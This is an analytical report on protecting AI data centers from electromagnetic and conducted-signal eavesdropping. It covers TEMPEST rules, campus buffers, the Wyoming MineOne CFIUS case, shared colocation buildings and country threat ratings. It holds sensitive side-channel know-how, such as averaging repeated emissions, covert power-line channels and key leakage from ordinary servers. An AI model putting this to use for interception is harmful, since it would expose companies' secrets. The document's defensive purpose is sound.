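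The easiest targets at an AI campus may be ordinary office equipment. A screen that redraws a still page 60 times a second emits 600 nearly identical copies in ten seconds, and an eavesdropper who averages them can improve the signal-to-noise ratio by about 28 dB. Decades ago, NSA testers captured displays from hundreds of yards away, although those displays used older technology. Talîmbă-Mengu and colleagues say that flat panels reduce some of the old leakage but add fast internal links and power supplies that can also leak.

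Administrators' consoles may show source code, training settings and passwords, though not model weights. Keyboards leak too, since each keystroke produces a distinctive burst. A control room might contain a dozen screens showing different things, which would mask each other's signals by about 10 dB, compared with 40 dB in the GPU hall. A control room next to the visitors' parking lot could therefore be a bigger TEMPEST problem than the hall behind it.

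Encryption keys are short, and the equipment that stores or uses them processes them over and over. Horvath and colleagues cite experiments that attacked AES, a standard encryption method, using far-field signals. Dedicated security hardware often mixes secret values with random numbers so that its emissions no longer correlate with the key. General-purpose servers that handle keys and GPUs that decrypt their own data may lack this protection.

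Consoles and key servers are also much cheaper to protect because there are few of them, they need much less power and cooling than GPUs, and they can go in an interior room. A small enclosure with 100 dB of attenuation would weaken their signals more than the distance and wall in the earlier example combined. A reviewer with a limited budget would probably get more from protecting these machines than from lining the outer wall of the GPU hall.

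### Signals on wires and pipes

The distance formula does not apply to conducted signals, whose loss in decibels is roughly proportional to the length of the conductor:

Lc = α × ℓ

Lc is the loss along the conductor, α is the loss per meter and ℓ is the length. Suppose a cable loses 1 dB every 100 meters. A signal traveling a kilometer along it would lose 10 dB, whereas a radio signal would lose 60 dB between 1 meter and a kilometer. The actual value of α varies widely with the cable and the frequency, and low frequencies usually travel farther.

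The U.S. Air Force therefore waives separation based on the length of the black line, usually 1,000 or 2,000 meters, rather than the radius of the site. The manual accepts 250 meters where a signal has to pass from red equipment to a pipe and then to a black line, provided the pipe stays on site and the power lines meet the usual conditions. It gives no reason, but each jump from one conductor to another weakens the signal. The manual also limits the voltage of signals within and between devices. Equipment can exceed that limit if it is in a shielded enclosure, or if the site has more than 10,000 meters of inspectable space (100 times the distance at which a facility reaches Zone C), shielded wires and ten times the usual separation.

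A black ground wire can pick up a signal and pass it to the metal shield around a black cable, which then carries it off the site. A designer who checks only the data wires would miss this route.

Power lines need filters that let electricity through at 50 or 60 Hz but block higher-frequency signals. According to MIRI, commercial TEMPEST filters typically also let through frequencies in the kilohertz range. In one experiment it cites, software deliberately varied a processor's power use to send about 1,000 bits a second along a power line. A GPU hall would not send a coded message by accident, but the slow rise and fall in power use during a synchronized training run is well within the range that such filters pass, and the power line carries the combined load of every GPU it serves. Someone measuring the line far beyond the fence could learn the timing of the run, though it is hard to see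 how they could learn the weights.

Liquid cooling also undermines the usual remedy of putting a nonconducting section in a metal pipe, because coolant still fills that section. MIRI says that voltage signals can travel through a column of water with almost no loss. It estimates that a purpose-built transmitter and receiver could exchange hundreds of thousands of bits a second this way, even through very pure water. Accidental signals would be much weaker. MIRI suggests grounding both the pipe and the water where they pass through the wall of a shielded enclosure. An AI company would also have to test the pipe with coolant in it, since an empty pipe could pass and still carry signals out once the cooling system was running.

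## Hostile presence nearby and company-owned campuses in the United States

The range estimates for a GPU hall assume that an eavesdropper is already in place with an antenna. The likelihood of this depends largely on who occupies the surrounding buildings. Under NSTISSC's 1993 instruction, the assessment of a site therefore includes how close it is to the establishments of certain countries, as well as how much space the owner controls. A hostile presence is an embassy, company or other establishment that a hostile intelligence service could use.

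Suppose a hall is 150 meters from an empty field on one side and 150 meters from a hostile state's warehouse on the other. Both sides get the same facility zone, but the warehouse is far more useful to a spy. It has electricity, its walls can hide an antenna, and people have a reason to come and go. A technician who works there also runs much less risk than one who has to set up equipment on a military base.

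An eavesdropper who occupies a building can record for years, while one in a parked van may attract attention within hours. If a signal repeats and the eavesdropper can align the repetitions, averaging a year of recordings instead of an hour improves the signal-to-noise ratio by about 39 dB. In free space, this is the same improvement as moving the antenna from 150 meters to less than 2 meters from the source. Few signals in a GPU hall would stay the same for a year, but equipment that uses one encryption key for a long time might produce such a signal.

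### The 200-meter rule and the 1995 threat list

In foreign countries with a low threat rating, the instruction requires a review of any facility that processes Top Secret information. A facility that processes Secret information needs a review only if it meets a further condition, such as being within 200 meters of an establishment of a listed country. The NSA redacted the kind of establishment, so the public can't tell whether state-owned companies count or only embassies and consulates.

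The rule determines only whether a CTTA has to look at the site. It doesn't make 200 meters a safe distance, since a radio signal is only 6 dB weaker there than at 100 meters.

The public transcription of the instruction mixes text that the NSA released with text that the transcriber read through the NSA's crayon marks. The transcriber put the recovered words in red, but plain-text copies lose the color. The 200-meter figure could be part of the recovered text. Some entries in the country list have question marks, so the transcription is poor evidence of which countries were listed.

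At first the instruction relied on the FBI's National Security Threat List. In September 1995 the committee replaced that list with one based on foreign governments' ability and motivation to conduct TEMPEST attacks against the US government. According to its memorandum, the FBI's list had been the best source available, but the FBI had compiled it without considering TEMPEST capabilities. The NSA's threat office then identified countries that had shown hostile intentions toward US interests and were known to exploit compromising emanations.

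The change made sense because a general list could trigger pointless reviews over hostile governments that couldn't collect emanations, and miss capable ones that weren't on it. But a country is "known to exploit" emanations only if someone has found out, so a careful intelligence service could keep its country off the list for years. NSTISSC partly covers this gap by telling reviewers to consider other countries that could pose a technical threat. The list also measures the threat to the US government, not to private developers, which would limit its use to an AI company.

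The NSA redacted most of the rule for sites inside the United States. In the legible part, Top Secret processing is one trigger. The 1995 amendments changed a condition of the other trigger along with the matching condition for low-threat countries, which suggests that both conditions used the country list. If so, a domestic site could need a review because a listed country has an establishment nearby. This is an inference from where the changes fall, and it doesn't show what distance would count as nearby in the United States. The U.S. Air Force manual offers some support, because it has reviewers consider proximity to establishments of countries on the 1995 list, with no exception for bases in the United States.

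### How much land a campus needs

A company that owns a large campus can deal with most of this by buying land. Keeping every outside building at least 200 meters from a 300-by-100-meter hall takes a plot of about 700 by 500 meters, or 86 acres. A 100-meter buffer, the threshold for Zone C, takes about 37 acres. Several halls can share one buffer, so the cost per hall falls as the campus grows.

Extra land protects less against conducted emanations than against radiated ones, so the company should also identify the occupants along the routes of outgoing copper lines and pipes. An occupant there may be better placed to intercept emanations than a closer neighbor with no such line or pipe nearby.

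### Legal authority beyond the fence

The definition of inspectable space depends partly on legal authority to find or remove an interceptor. On its own land, a company has much of the practical power of a base commander. It can search the grounds, tow vehicles, remove devices and tell visitors to leave. But it has no right to search a neighbor's land or a van on a public road. It can photograph the van from its own side of the fence, but a photograph won't show whether a receiver is inside.

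NSTISSC's definition of inspectable space does not specify who must hold the authority. The FBI can investigate espionage anywhere in the country, so on a very loose reading the whole United States would qualify. That would make the boundary meaningless, and the U.S. Air Force manual doesn't use that reading.

The manual's one-hour limit for access on foreign bases suggests a practical test of whether someone with the power to search the van could reach it and search it within an hour. An agreement with the sheriff or the local FBI office could bring officers to the road quickly, but they would still generally need probable cause to search the vehicle. A van that is only receiving signals gives them very little evidence of a crime.

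The driver might not be breaking the federal wiretap law. *Eavesdropping On the Electromagnetic Emanations of Digital Equipment* (1993), a draft legal note, argues that the law covers only communications, and that a computer's accidental emissions are not an attempt to communicate. The note is old and is a work of advocacy, so it doesn't settle the question. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 has since made it a federal crime to steal trade secrets for a foreign government, and secret model weights would probably qualify. Prosecutors would still need evidence, but the note points out that this kind of eavesdropping has "no classic scene of the crime" and that investigators would probably discover it only while looking into something else.

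Under the legal half of the definition, then, a private owner without help from the police or the FBI can count only the space up to the property line. A reviewer might still include a bare field beyond that line, because a spy there would be too exposed, but not a busy road with trucks parked along it.

The company can extend its authority by agreement, such as by leasing the neighboring field or paying the owner for the right to enter and search it at short notice. It could also ask the county to close a minor road, or place the halls on the far side of the campus from a major road.

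### Contractors, drones and neighboring land

Large AI campuses often expand while the first halls are running, so construction crews may work near sensitive equipment for years. NSTISSC asks reviewers to consider how the site controls cleaners, vending staff and the people who maintain telephone and power lines. Construction crews belong in the same category. A receiver in a contractor's truck 5 meters from the wall picks up a signal 26 dB stronger than a receiver 100 meters away.

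The presence of contractors doesn't have to shrink the inspectable space if their contracts let the company search their vehicles, trailers and storage yards without notice. A contractor's office or a utility's locked substation that company guards may not enter would leave a gap in that space.

Drones are harder to deal with because the company doesn't control the air above its land. Federal law generally prevents private owners from shooting down or jamming drones. Ordinary small drones must stay below 400 feet (about 120 meters), but a spy could ignore that limit. A receiver 20 meters above the roof would get a signal 14 dB stronger than at 100 meters, and large cooling openings could let more of the signal out.

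A typical small drone can stay up for only about half an hour, and its motors add radio noise. Half an hour might be long enough to record the timing of a training run or the contents of a poorly protected screen, but not to extract the weights of a large model. A drone that lands on the roof and switches off its motors can record for much longer, but the company owns the roof, so guards can inspect it and remove anything they find. A cautious reviewer would leave the air out of the inspectable space and include the roof only if someone checks it.

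Land sales can shrink the inspectable space years after a review, even if the company keeps its whole buffer. For example, a reviewer may have counted a neighbor's empty lot as inspectable space because it was too exposed for a spy to use. If the neighbor sells the lot, the new owner may put up a building that could hide a spy.

### The Wyoming case

In June 2022, MineOne bought 12.06 acres in Cheyenne, Wyoming, for a cryptocurrency mining facility. The land was within a mile of Francis E. Warren Air Force Base, home to Minuteman III nuclear missiles. It was also next door to a Microsoft data center that supported the Pentagon, according to The Japan Times (2023). CoStar's *Wyoming Data Center Site Up for Grabs After US Bans China-Controlled Firm* describes the plot as part of a 620-acre business park whose occupants include Microsoft and Walmart.

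A search of local records might not have revealed the connection with China. According to the presidential order *Regarding the Acquisition of Certain Real Property of Cheyenne Leads by MineOne* (Federal Register, 2024), Chinese nationals held their majority stake through a British Virgin Islands company. The buyers also included a British Virgin Islands partnership and two Delaware companies, one with Wyoming in its name. Anyone listing neighbors for a countermeasure review would have to trace ownership through several such layers.

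In August 2022, a Microsoft team that assesses national security threats reported the site to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), an interagency body that the Treasury secretary chairs. The team warned that the location could let China "pursue full-spectrum intelligence collection operations". Officials later said only that a public tip had led them to investigate, but Fortune (2024) cites a New York Times report that the tip came from Microsoft. MineOne filed the purchase with CFIUS only after that investigation.

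President Biden prohibited the purchase on May 13, 2024, under section 721 of the Defense Production Act. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) was created in 1975 and at first mainly studied foreign investment (Lower, *CFIUS Authority and History*, 2024). The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018 gave it power over land near certain sensitive government sites. According to Cleary Trade Watch's *President Biden Issues Order Requiring Chinese Owner to Divest Cryptocurrency Mining Facility* (2024), the order was the first presidential prohibition under the expanded real-estate powers and the eighth of any kind in the committee's history.

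The order gave MineOne 90 days to remove its equipment and everything it had built, including utilities and underground work, and 120 days to sell the site. In the meantime, MineOne could enter the site or connect to it remotely only to carry out the order. CFIUS could inspect the premises and computer systems, interview staff and reject a buyer. A few days before the order, CleanSpark, a US bitcoin miner, had agreed to buy two MineOne sites in Cheyenne for $18.75 million. CleanSpark had completed the purchase by August 2024, according to TheEnergyMag's *CleanSpark Acquires 75MW Cheyenne Bitcoin Mining Sites* (2024).

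CFIUS objected to the combination of location and equipment. The U.S. Treasury's *Statement on the President's Decision Prohibiting the Acquisition by MineOne Cloud Computing* (2024) describes some of the equipment as foreign-sourced and potentially capable of supporting surveillance. By law, any negotiated settlement must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor, and CFIUS concluded that no agreement with MineOne could meet that standard. Neither the order nor the statement mentions compromising emanations or accuses MineOne of collecting anything.

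For TEMPEST purposes, the data center next door was probably more exposed than the base, because a signal is 24 dB weaker at a mile than at 100 meters. But the legal basis for the order was the distance to the base.

### What foreign-investment review can do for an AI campus

The U.S. Treasury's *31 CFR Part 802* sets out which land purchases, leases and concessions CFIUS can review. Apart from ports, the land must be near a listed military installation or other listed US government property, usually within one mile of the boundary but within 100 miles for some installations. The foreign buyer must also gain at least three of four rights: to enter the land, keep others out, develop it and attach fixed structures to it.

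| Event near an AI campus | Can CFIUS review it? |
|---|---|
| A foreign company buys the next plot, with a listed site in range | Usually, if it gains at least three of the four rights |
| A foreign company buys the next plot, with no listed site in range and no port involved | Not under the real-estate rules |
| A foreign company takes over an American business next door | Possibly, under separate rules for investment in US businesses |
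| A foreign investor buys a stake in the campus itself | Possibly, under the same investment rules |
| An American rents the next plot and secretly works for a foreign service | Not normally, unless the deal is a way of evading the rules |
| Someone parks a van or flies a drone nearby | No |

CFIUS is thus better placed to keep a hostile investor out of the campus than to keep a hostile neighbor away from it. *Data Center Security* (2026), a guide for developers by the law firm WilmerHale, likewise treats these as separate questions, advising developers to check whether a site is near a listed installation or in a covered port and to screen investors and joint-venture partners.

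Some campuses will be covered by chance, because a circle with a radius of 100 miles contains more than 31,000 square miles (National Law Review) and a 2024 rule added 59 installations to the list (Federal Register). When CFIUS has jurisdiction over a purchase, it considers the threat, the vulnerability and the consequences for national security. That might allow it to consider a nearby AI campus too, although the Wyoming order refers only to the base.

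The Treasury can't easily close the remaining gap, because the 2018 law covers military installations and other US government property. Protecting land around privately owned campuses would probably take an act of Congress. During the 2024 rulemaking, commenters asked the Treasury to widen the one-mile limit to 30 miles and to ban all foreign companies from building within 100 miles of a base. The Treasury rejected both ideas and kept reviewing deals one at a time. The new rule also does not apply to earlier purchases, so a foreign company that already owned land near a newly listed site may keep it.

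CFIUS is also slow compared with an eavesdropper, and the order came 21 months after Microsoft's report. Filing under the real-estate rules is voluntary, so the committee often has to rely on tips. In August 2026, Senator Bernie Moreno publicly asked for a review of a Chinese solar manufacturer's planned site near Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio, according to IANS's *Chinese firm near US air base draws scrutiny* (2026). Paul, Weiss' *President Biden Orders Chinese Crypto Company to Divest Real Estate* notes that there is no deadline for undoing a completed deal. However, a forced sale can't recover anything a neighbor has already recorded.

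The Commerce Department has separate powers over foreign adversaries' technology. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) reports that the department drafted limits on selling Chinese equipment to US data centers, but that the Trump administration shelved them in early 2026. Such limits could matter more than rules about neighboring land, because a compromised device inside a data hall is closer than any neighbor and may have a network connection.

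An AI company that wants protection from its neighbors must therefore arrange most of it privately. It can buy the adjoining land, negotiate a right of first refusal, or ask the owner of a business park to restrict resale. It should also watch local land sales and report suspicious ones, as Microsoft did within about two months of MineOne's purchase.

### Is the domestic risk still minimal?

In 1994, the Joint Security Commission judged that the domestic threat was minimal, but it was assessing the threat to government secrets. Frontier model weights are a different kind of target. Companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers to train and run these models.

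There is also some evidence that attackers want to steal intellectual property from AI data centers. In *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, TIME journalist Perrigo describes a report by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government. Gladstone's researchers heard of such a theft from a leading US technology company's AI data center. The public account doesn't identify the company or explain how the thief got in, so it is better evidence that attackers want this material than of how they would get it.

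The Wyoming case weakens one of the reasons for the 1994 judgment, that a foreign government would be unlikely to risk collection in a place it did not control. A Chinese-owned company held land beside a sensitive data center for almost two years, and had to sell when the government objected. If a foreign intelligence service had been using the site, ordinary business would have given it cover and its staff would have run little risk of arrest. There is no public evidence that this happened. Microsoft raised concerns quickly, which suggests that such a site isn't easy to hide.

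Wyden and Brown warn in their 2026 letter that foreign adversaries could use these methods to steal strategically important technology from US companies. They add that published research has made the methods available to criminals, surveillance mercenaries and private investigators.

On the other side, a more valuable model's signals are no easier to read, because masking by thousands of GPUs and the size of the weights protect a model equally well whatever its value. The Commission found in *Physical, Technical, and Procedural Security* that insiders were involved in the great majority of past compromises. It found no documented case of a foreign agent breaking into a classified area inside the United States. Gladstone's account of weak security at AI developers also supports the argument that spies have easier options.

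The Commission's own method of weighing likely loss against cost can accommodate both arguments. A countermeasure is worth buying if:

p × r × V > c

Here p is the probability that an eavesdropper would succeed without the countermeasure, r is the share of that risk the countermeasure removes, V is the loss if the eavesdropper succeeds, and c is the cost of the countermeasure. Suppose losing a model would cost $10 billion. Shielding that costs $200 million and removes all the risk is worthwhile only if p is above 2 percent. Moving the key servers to a protected interior room for $1 million is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of a successful attack by more than 0.01 percentage points.

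Two percent looks far too high for bulk theft of weights through the air from a well-spaced campus, given how little the published experiments have recovered. The Commission's judgment still holds for that kind of theft. It is less convincing for keys, administrators' screens and outgoing metal lines, where an attack is more practical and protection is cheap. It is also less convincing for a campus with halls close to a road or to land that anyone can buy.

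Land differs from other countermeasures because the company may not be able to get it later. Edouard Harris, who co-wrote the Gladstone report, warns that companies could end up with dozens of sites that they can't retrofit to the necessary security level. Even a company that accepts the 1994 judgment therefore has a reason to buy a wide buffer at the start, particularly where land is cheap.

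## Shared colocation buildings

A company that owns a campus can move its boundary outward by buying more land, but one that rents a cage in a colocation building usually can't, because another customer already rents the space on the other side of the partition. According to *Greening Multi-Tenant Data Center Demand Response* (2015), tenants usually keep full control of their own servers, and the operator provides only the building's support systems, such as power and cooling.

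Sharing a building makes a countermeasure review much harder to pass because the tenant controls only a few meters around its equipment and can't search the neighboring racks, which a hostile intelligence service can lease.

### Distances inside a shared building

A reviewer would measure from the nearest rack to the nearest uncontrolled space in any direction, including up and down. The last column below shows how much more signal loss each arrangement would need to match 100 meters of open air. These values are based on the U.S. Air Force manual's figures for walls and floors.

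| Nearest uncontrolled space | Distance from the nearest rack | Extra loss needed |
|---|---|---|
| The next cage, behind wire mesh | 1 m | 40 dB |
| Another tenant's hall, behind a brick wall | 3 m | 26.5 dB |
| Another tenant's hall, above a poured concrete ceiling | 3 m | 10.5 dB |

An upstairs neighbor is therefore much less of a concern than one on the same floor. An ordinary cage has wide mesh openings and a loose door, so a reviewer could not count on it to weaken the signal at all. The 1-meter figure is approximate because the distance formula is less reliable so close to a large source.

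The first two arrangements fall into facility Zone A. The third falls into Zone B in the upward direction because of the concrete ceiling. GPU racks with no TEMPEST test results count as Zone C equipment, which gets a warning in both zones. Testing could remove the warning for the upstairs neighbor if the racks qualify as Zone B equipment, which gets no warning in a Zone B facility. For neighbors on the same floor, only equipment whose signals stay within about a meter avoids the warning.

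NSTISSC's 1995 guidance adds that a site may need further precautions if it has less than 8 meters of inspectable space or is a "common wall facility", one that shares a building, wall, floor or ceiling with uninspectable areas. A tenant in a cage normally meets both conditions. NSTISSC tells the installer to ask the CTTA which precautions to take rather than listing them, but a private company with no classified work doesn't have a CTTA.

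Other equipment also masks a rack's signal less well when the receiver is in the same building. Suppose a tenant has 100 racks that emit equally strong, unrelated signals. At a fence 100 meters away, the signals from the other 99 racks are together about 20 dB stronger than the signal from any single rack. If a receiver in the next cage is 1 meter from the nearest rack and about 10 meters from the rest, the other 99 together are only about as strong as the nearest one. The GPUs inside the nearest rack would still mask one another.

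Even so, stealing a frontier model's weights in bulk through the air from the next cage looks impractical, given how little researchers have recovered at 1 meter. A neighbor would be more likely to learn a model's architecture, the timing of a training run or an encryption key.

### A neighbor with a lease

A spy who leases space in a colocation building has the same cover as one who leases a warehouse beside a campus, but is within a few meters of the AI company's racks. The spy could hide receivers inside ordinary server cases. Each tenant has full control of its own servers, so the building's guards would have no reason to open them.

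A landlord can usually enter a customer's cage in an emergency, but that right doesn't necessarily extend to opening the customer's servers. A reviewer might count part of the building as inspectable space if the landlord reserved the right to inspect any rack at less than an hour's notice and agreed to do so when the AI company asked. Other customers would probably refuse, because those racks hold their own secrets. The AI company would presumably refuse a neighbor's request for the same right.

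Neighbors also change, so a review of who shares the floor could be out of date within months, and a leaseholder may be a reseller that sublets its racks. Foreign-investment review helps little because its real-estate rules cover leases only in ports or near listed government sites.

A neighbor can also install radio equipment. The Air Force manual requires 5 meters between a fixed transmitter and Zone C equipment, and 10 meters for the leakiest equipment. A tenant cannot enforce either distance on the other side of a partition.

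### Shared power, pipes and cables

The Air Force manual has exemptions for long lines and high-voltage power on controlled ground, but they don't help if the same line also serves the next cage. The remaining options are separation, filters and nonconducting breaks.

Filters and breaks are also hard to place correctly in a small space. The manual says to install power filters beyond the distance at which someone could intercept the equipment's signals, or to shield the incoming side out to that distance. Otherwise the clean side of the filter can pick up the signals again. For untested equipment, that distance may be as much as 100 meters, far more than the width of a cage.

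#### Power distribution

Changes in power use during training are easier to observe when customers share a power feed. *Rented Oscillations* (2026) models each training run in a multi-tenant data center as a series of power pulses with its own rhythm. Requests to deployed models arrive independently, so their combined power use is nearly constant. Another customer on the feed might therefore pick out one company's training run by its rhythm, but would learn much less about its deployed models.

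The manual calls for a separate circuit for red equipment, running from the breaker box, with filters if a test shows signals escaping. The tenant can ask for its own circuit, but the landlord controls the breaker box and decides what else to connect to it. Many buildings also have a large uninterruptible power supply, which should block most emanations because it converts the incoming current. This protects against someone on the utility's side but does little against a neighbor who draws power from the same output.

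#### Grounding

Safety codes require the building's metal parts to form one connected electrical system. According to the Air Force manual, noise that a filter diverts to ground can circulate through the branches of the ground system and reach conductors that leave the inspectable space.

A red signal ground must connect to the earth electrode inside the inspectable space. In a colocation building, the landlord owns the electrode, and it serves the whole building. A tenant could ask for an isolated ground, which is an insulated wire that runs separately from the cage to the building's main switchgear. This wire would avoid the shared ground wires in the hall, but it would still join the other tenants' ground wires at the switchgear.

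#### Chilled-water pipes

The pipes that cool the racks can't meet NSTISSC's one-meter rule for metal pipes that leave the inspectable space. In a shared building, the same cooling loop may also serve a neighboring customer.

The usual alternative is a nonconducting section of pipe at the boundary. In a cage, the pipe beyond that section would still be close enough to the racks to pick up their signals, and the coolant could carry signals through the section. The tenant would also need permission to alter the landlord's pipes, and NSTISSC warns that codes may forbid some materials in pressurized systems.

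A tenant could run its own coolant loop and pass the heat to the landlord's water through a heat exchanger inside the cage. That would keep the two liquids apart, but a metal exchanger would still connect the pipes electrically.

#### Cable trays

Cable trays often carry many customers' lines over the same racks. The Air Force manual forbids red and black copper lines in a common tray and requires a gap of 5 centimeters between them, or 15 centimeters if they run side by side for 30 meters or more. Copper lines that leave the inspectable space must stay a meter from untested red equipment.

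A tenant can solve the problem of red cables by using fiber for its own links, but it can't make its neighbors use fiber, and their copper cables may pass directly above its GPUs. The manual also tells sites to account for every cable that passes through a secure area and to remove unused ones, because they can still act as antennas. In a colocation building, the unused cables may belong to former customers.

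#### Management networks

The landlord's management network may connect power meters, temperature sensors, leak detectors and badge readers throughout the building. Under the manual, it would be a black local network, and its copper wiring and equipment would have to stay a meter from the racks, but sensors that measure a rack's power or temperature have to be much closer.

Fiber or optical isolators at the edge of the cage would stop stray signals but not the meter readings. A meter that reports every few minutes can reveal when a training run starts, and a faster one might reveal its rhythm. Anyone who breaks into the network can get this information without a radio receiver. A tenant could ask the landlord to collect fewer readings, but the landlord needs some for billing and safety.

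### American and Chinese tenants under one roof

Shah and Feldman argue that the US government worries about which chips China can get and gives too little attention to where American companies run theirs. By their figures, colocation accounts for more than 90 percent of the world's public data centers and roughly a fifth of global computing capacity. The second figure is more informative, because they don't define "public" and a data center that accepts outside customers may be a colocation building almost by definition.

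Chinese companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are investing billions of dollars in data centers across Southeast Asia, where American companies are also looking for space. Shah and Feldman warn that an American company could be training its best models inches from a tenant subject to China's intelligence laws. They show that one tenant could have the opportunity to steal from another, but they give no example of this happening.

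Their main concern is tampering. Short-term contractors often replace servers in these buildings, and someone with regular access could plant a device or swap in an altered part. They also point to flaws in GPUs, management systems, and the virtualization software that lets several customers share one machine. They don't discuss compromising emanations, though a planted device could be a radio receiver.

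| Risk | What the attacker needs | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | Access to the servers or to replacement parts | Escorts, seals and inspection of parts |
| Software flaws | An account or network connection on a shared system | Dedicated servers and prompt updates |
| Compromising emanations | A nearby receiver or a connection to shared metal | Distance, shielding and filters |

Most tenants should deal with tampering and software flaws first, because either could let an attacker copy complete weight files without reconstructing them from a faint signal. But fixing both would not protect a tenant against a receiver in the next cage. Neither would the security standards that Shah and Feldman propose for sensitive AI projects, which would cover building access, staff screening and hardware vetting.

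### The January 2025 rule on storing weights

In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued an export rule that restricted where companies could store model weights and set security conditions for the data centers that held them. According to Shah and Feldman, one condition was to keep the weights on separate servers from other companies' data. The department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, which Shah and Feldman describe as "effectively dead".

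The separate-server condition would have helped mainly against software attacks, because other customers' programs could not run on the machine that held the weights. It would have done little about emanations, because a dedicated server can still be a meter from another customer's rack and share a power feed and cooling loop with it.

A 2024 proposal would have required US cloud providers to check the identity of customers who used their servers to train AI models. As Shah and Feldman describe it, the proposal would not have covered the typical colocation neighbor, because colocation tenants bring their own servers. They also say the proposal is effectively dead.

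### The operators' case

Shared buildings are cheaper because tenants split the cost of substations, backup generators, chillers and guards. They can also be available sooner, because an existing building already has its permits and grid connection, which a company building its own campus may wait years to get. Some US states are considering limits on new data centers, which makes existing space more attractive.

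Speed is a weaker argument when the buildings are full. Shah and Feldman report that vacancies have been close to zero for three years and that tenants take whatever space they can get. Such a tenant has little power to demand an empty buffer or a say over its neighbors.

Operators also have a reason to keep their customer lists secret, because a spy who doesn't know which building holds a company's GPUs can't deliberately rent the cage next to them. Secrecy protects the AI company only until someone learns the location, for example from a contractor or a delivery record, but telling every tenant who the others are would remove that protection.

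For most customers, the savings from sharing a building are probably worth the added risk that someone intercepts their equipment's emanations. The case for sharing is much weaker for a frontier developer, which has more to lose and can more easily afford its own building.

### What each remedy changes

| Remedy | What changes in the review | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-building lease | The controlled distance extends at least to the outer walls, and the other tenants leave | The landlord's staff may still run the power and cooling |
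| Dedicated hall with a buffer | The controlled distance grows by the width of the buffer | Other tenants stay in the building, usually on the same power and cooling |
| Shielded racks | The racks could get a Zone A equipment rating if they pass the test | The neighbors and the distance to them |
| Disclosure and veto of neighbors | A hostile presence becomes less likely | Distance and shared metal |
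| Frontier weights kept elsewhere | The information in the building becomes less sensitive | The building and everyone in it |

Leasing the whole building solves the most problems. It puts the shared pipes and trays inside the tenant's space. NSTISSC also waives power filters if the building's transformer is within the inspectable space and supplies an average load of at least 100 kilovolt-amperes. The company then controls a small campus, although the GPUs in a building on a city street may still be only a few meters from the sidewalk.

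A buffer uses a lot of floor space. Surrounding a cage 20 meters square with 20 meters of empty floor, enough for Zone B, would take a hall 60 meters square, or nine times the cage's area. An 8-inch reinforced concrete wall provides 12 dB of loss, equivalent to quadrupling the distance, so a 5-meter buffer behind one is comparable to 20 meters of open air. The cage and buffer together would then take only 2.25 times the cage's area. A building test would have to confirm this. Untested GPU racks would still get a warning in Zone B, and the floors above and below would need protection too.

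Shielding is more practical for a small number of racks. The Air Force requires a shielded room to provide 50 dB of attenuation, which is more than the 40 dB shortfall at 1 meter. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and others calls for shielded rack enclosures around the systems that process the most sensitive weights. The tenant could install these without its neighbors' cooperation, but would need the landlord's approval to change the power and cooling connections.

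MIRI sketches a cheaper design with a sheet-metal enclosure around eight racks, which don't touch it. Cables, coolant and air enter through passages with at least two right-angle bends. The design also includes jammers, sensors and inspections, and MIRI estimates that the materials would cost less than 1 percent as much as the computing cluster. The estimate comes from a three-week study of how to stop an operator from smuggling data out. The design allows leaks of a few kilobits a second, which is slow enough to protect a large model's weights, but a 256-bit key could leak in less than a second.

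Choosing neighbors has some precedent. NSTISSC considers a technical attack on the most restricted intelligence unlikely to come from an adjoining area under US control, because only people with US security clearances can enter it. A colocation tenant can't expect its neighbors to have clearances. It could ask for the right to reject new tenants in the adjoining cages and on the floors above and below, but it would need to know who really owns each one. The owners of MineOne, in Wyoming, held their stake through several companies, and a landlord may check only the first.

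The company would not need most of these measures if it kept frontier weights and the encryption keys for frontier models out of shared buildings. It could still use rented space to prepare data or run models whose weights are already public. A customized version of a public model would need more care, because its valuable part may be a small set of added weights.

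## How countries are rated for TEMPEST threat

NSTISSC's 1993 instruction rates places outside the United States as high, medium or low threat environments. Its Annex A, which is Secret, assigns the ratings. Even if a company keeps its frontier models out of shared buildings, the choice of country matters, because a campus abroad may have plenty of land but a foreign intelligence service may operate freely just outside the fence.

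### What the rating appears to weigh

The NSA redacted most of the definitions and withheld seven pages that presumably contain the ratings themselves. The legible phrases suggest that a rating depends on what the local intelligence service can do, how much it wants to target Americans, and what its government would lose if the service were caught.

The evidence for each factor is thin. The background section of NSTISSC's instruction mentions "political risks" and "intelligence capabilities within the targeted country" in the same sentence. One factor in Annex A concerns intelligence services targeting a "presence", most likely the American one. The definitions of medium and low environments both end with a phrase about what would happen if someone discovered the exploitation. No such phrase is legible in the definition of a high environment, perhaps because a hostile government would have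 little to lose from discovery. Annex A also mentions vulnerabilities and "exploitation potential", so the rating may depend partly on how exposed US sites are.

A simple model shows why the cost of being caught matters. A government has a reason to collect if:

q × V > c + s × L

Here q is the probability that the operation succeeds, V is the value of the information, c is the cost of the operation, s is the probability of discovery, and L is the loss if the operation is discovered. Suppose an operation costs $5 million, succeeds 10 percent of the time and has a 5 percent chance of discovery. A hostile government that would lose only $20 million if discovered would collect any information worth more than $60 million. A friendly government that would lose $1 billion in trade and military aid would collect only information worth more than $550 million.

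A frontier model could be worth more than either amount. The loss from getting caught might also be smaller, since spying on a company usually causes less of a crisis than spying on an embassy. A country could therefore deserve a low rating for US government offices and a higher one for an AI campus.

### What each rating triggers

| Threat environment | Sites that need a review | Other legible rules |
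|---|---|---|
| High | Any that process information, from UNCLASSIFIED to TOP SECRET | The strongest protection applies |
| Medium | Redacted | No countermeasures for sites that process only UNCLASSIFIED information |
| Low | Those that process TOP SECRET, and those that process SECRET if they meet a further condition | None |

In a low environment, one of the two conditions for Secret information is the 200-meter rule. The other is mostly redacted, but the visible text includes "an entity other than a federal department/agency", which could refer to contractors or to buildings that the government shares.

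The country can therefore matter more than the classification label. An office that handles only unclassified visa appointments needs a review if it is in a high-threat capital, while one that handles Secret documents in a low-threat capital may not need one.

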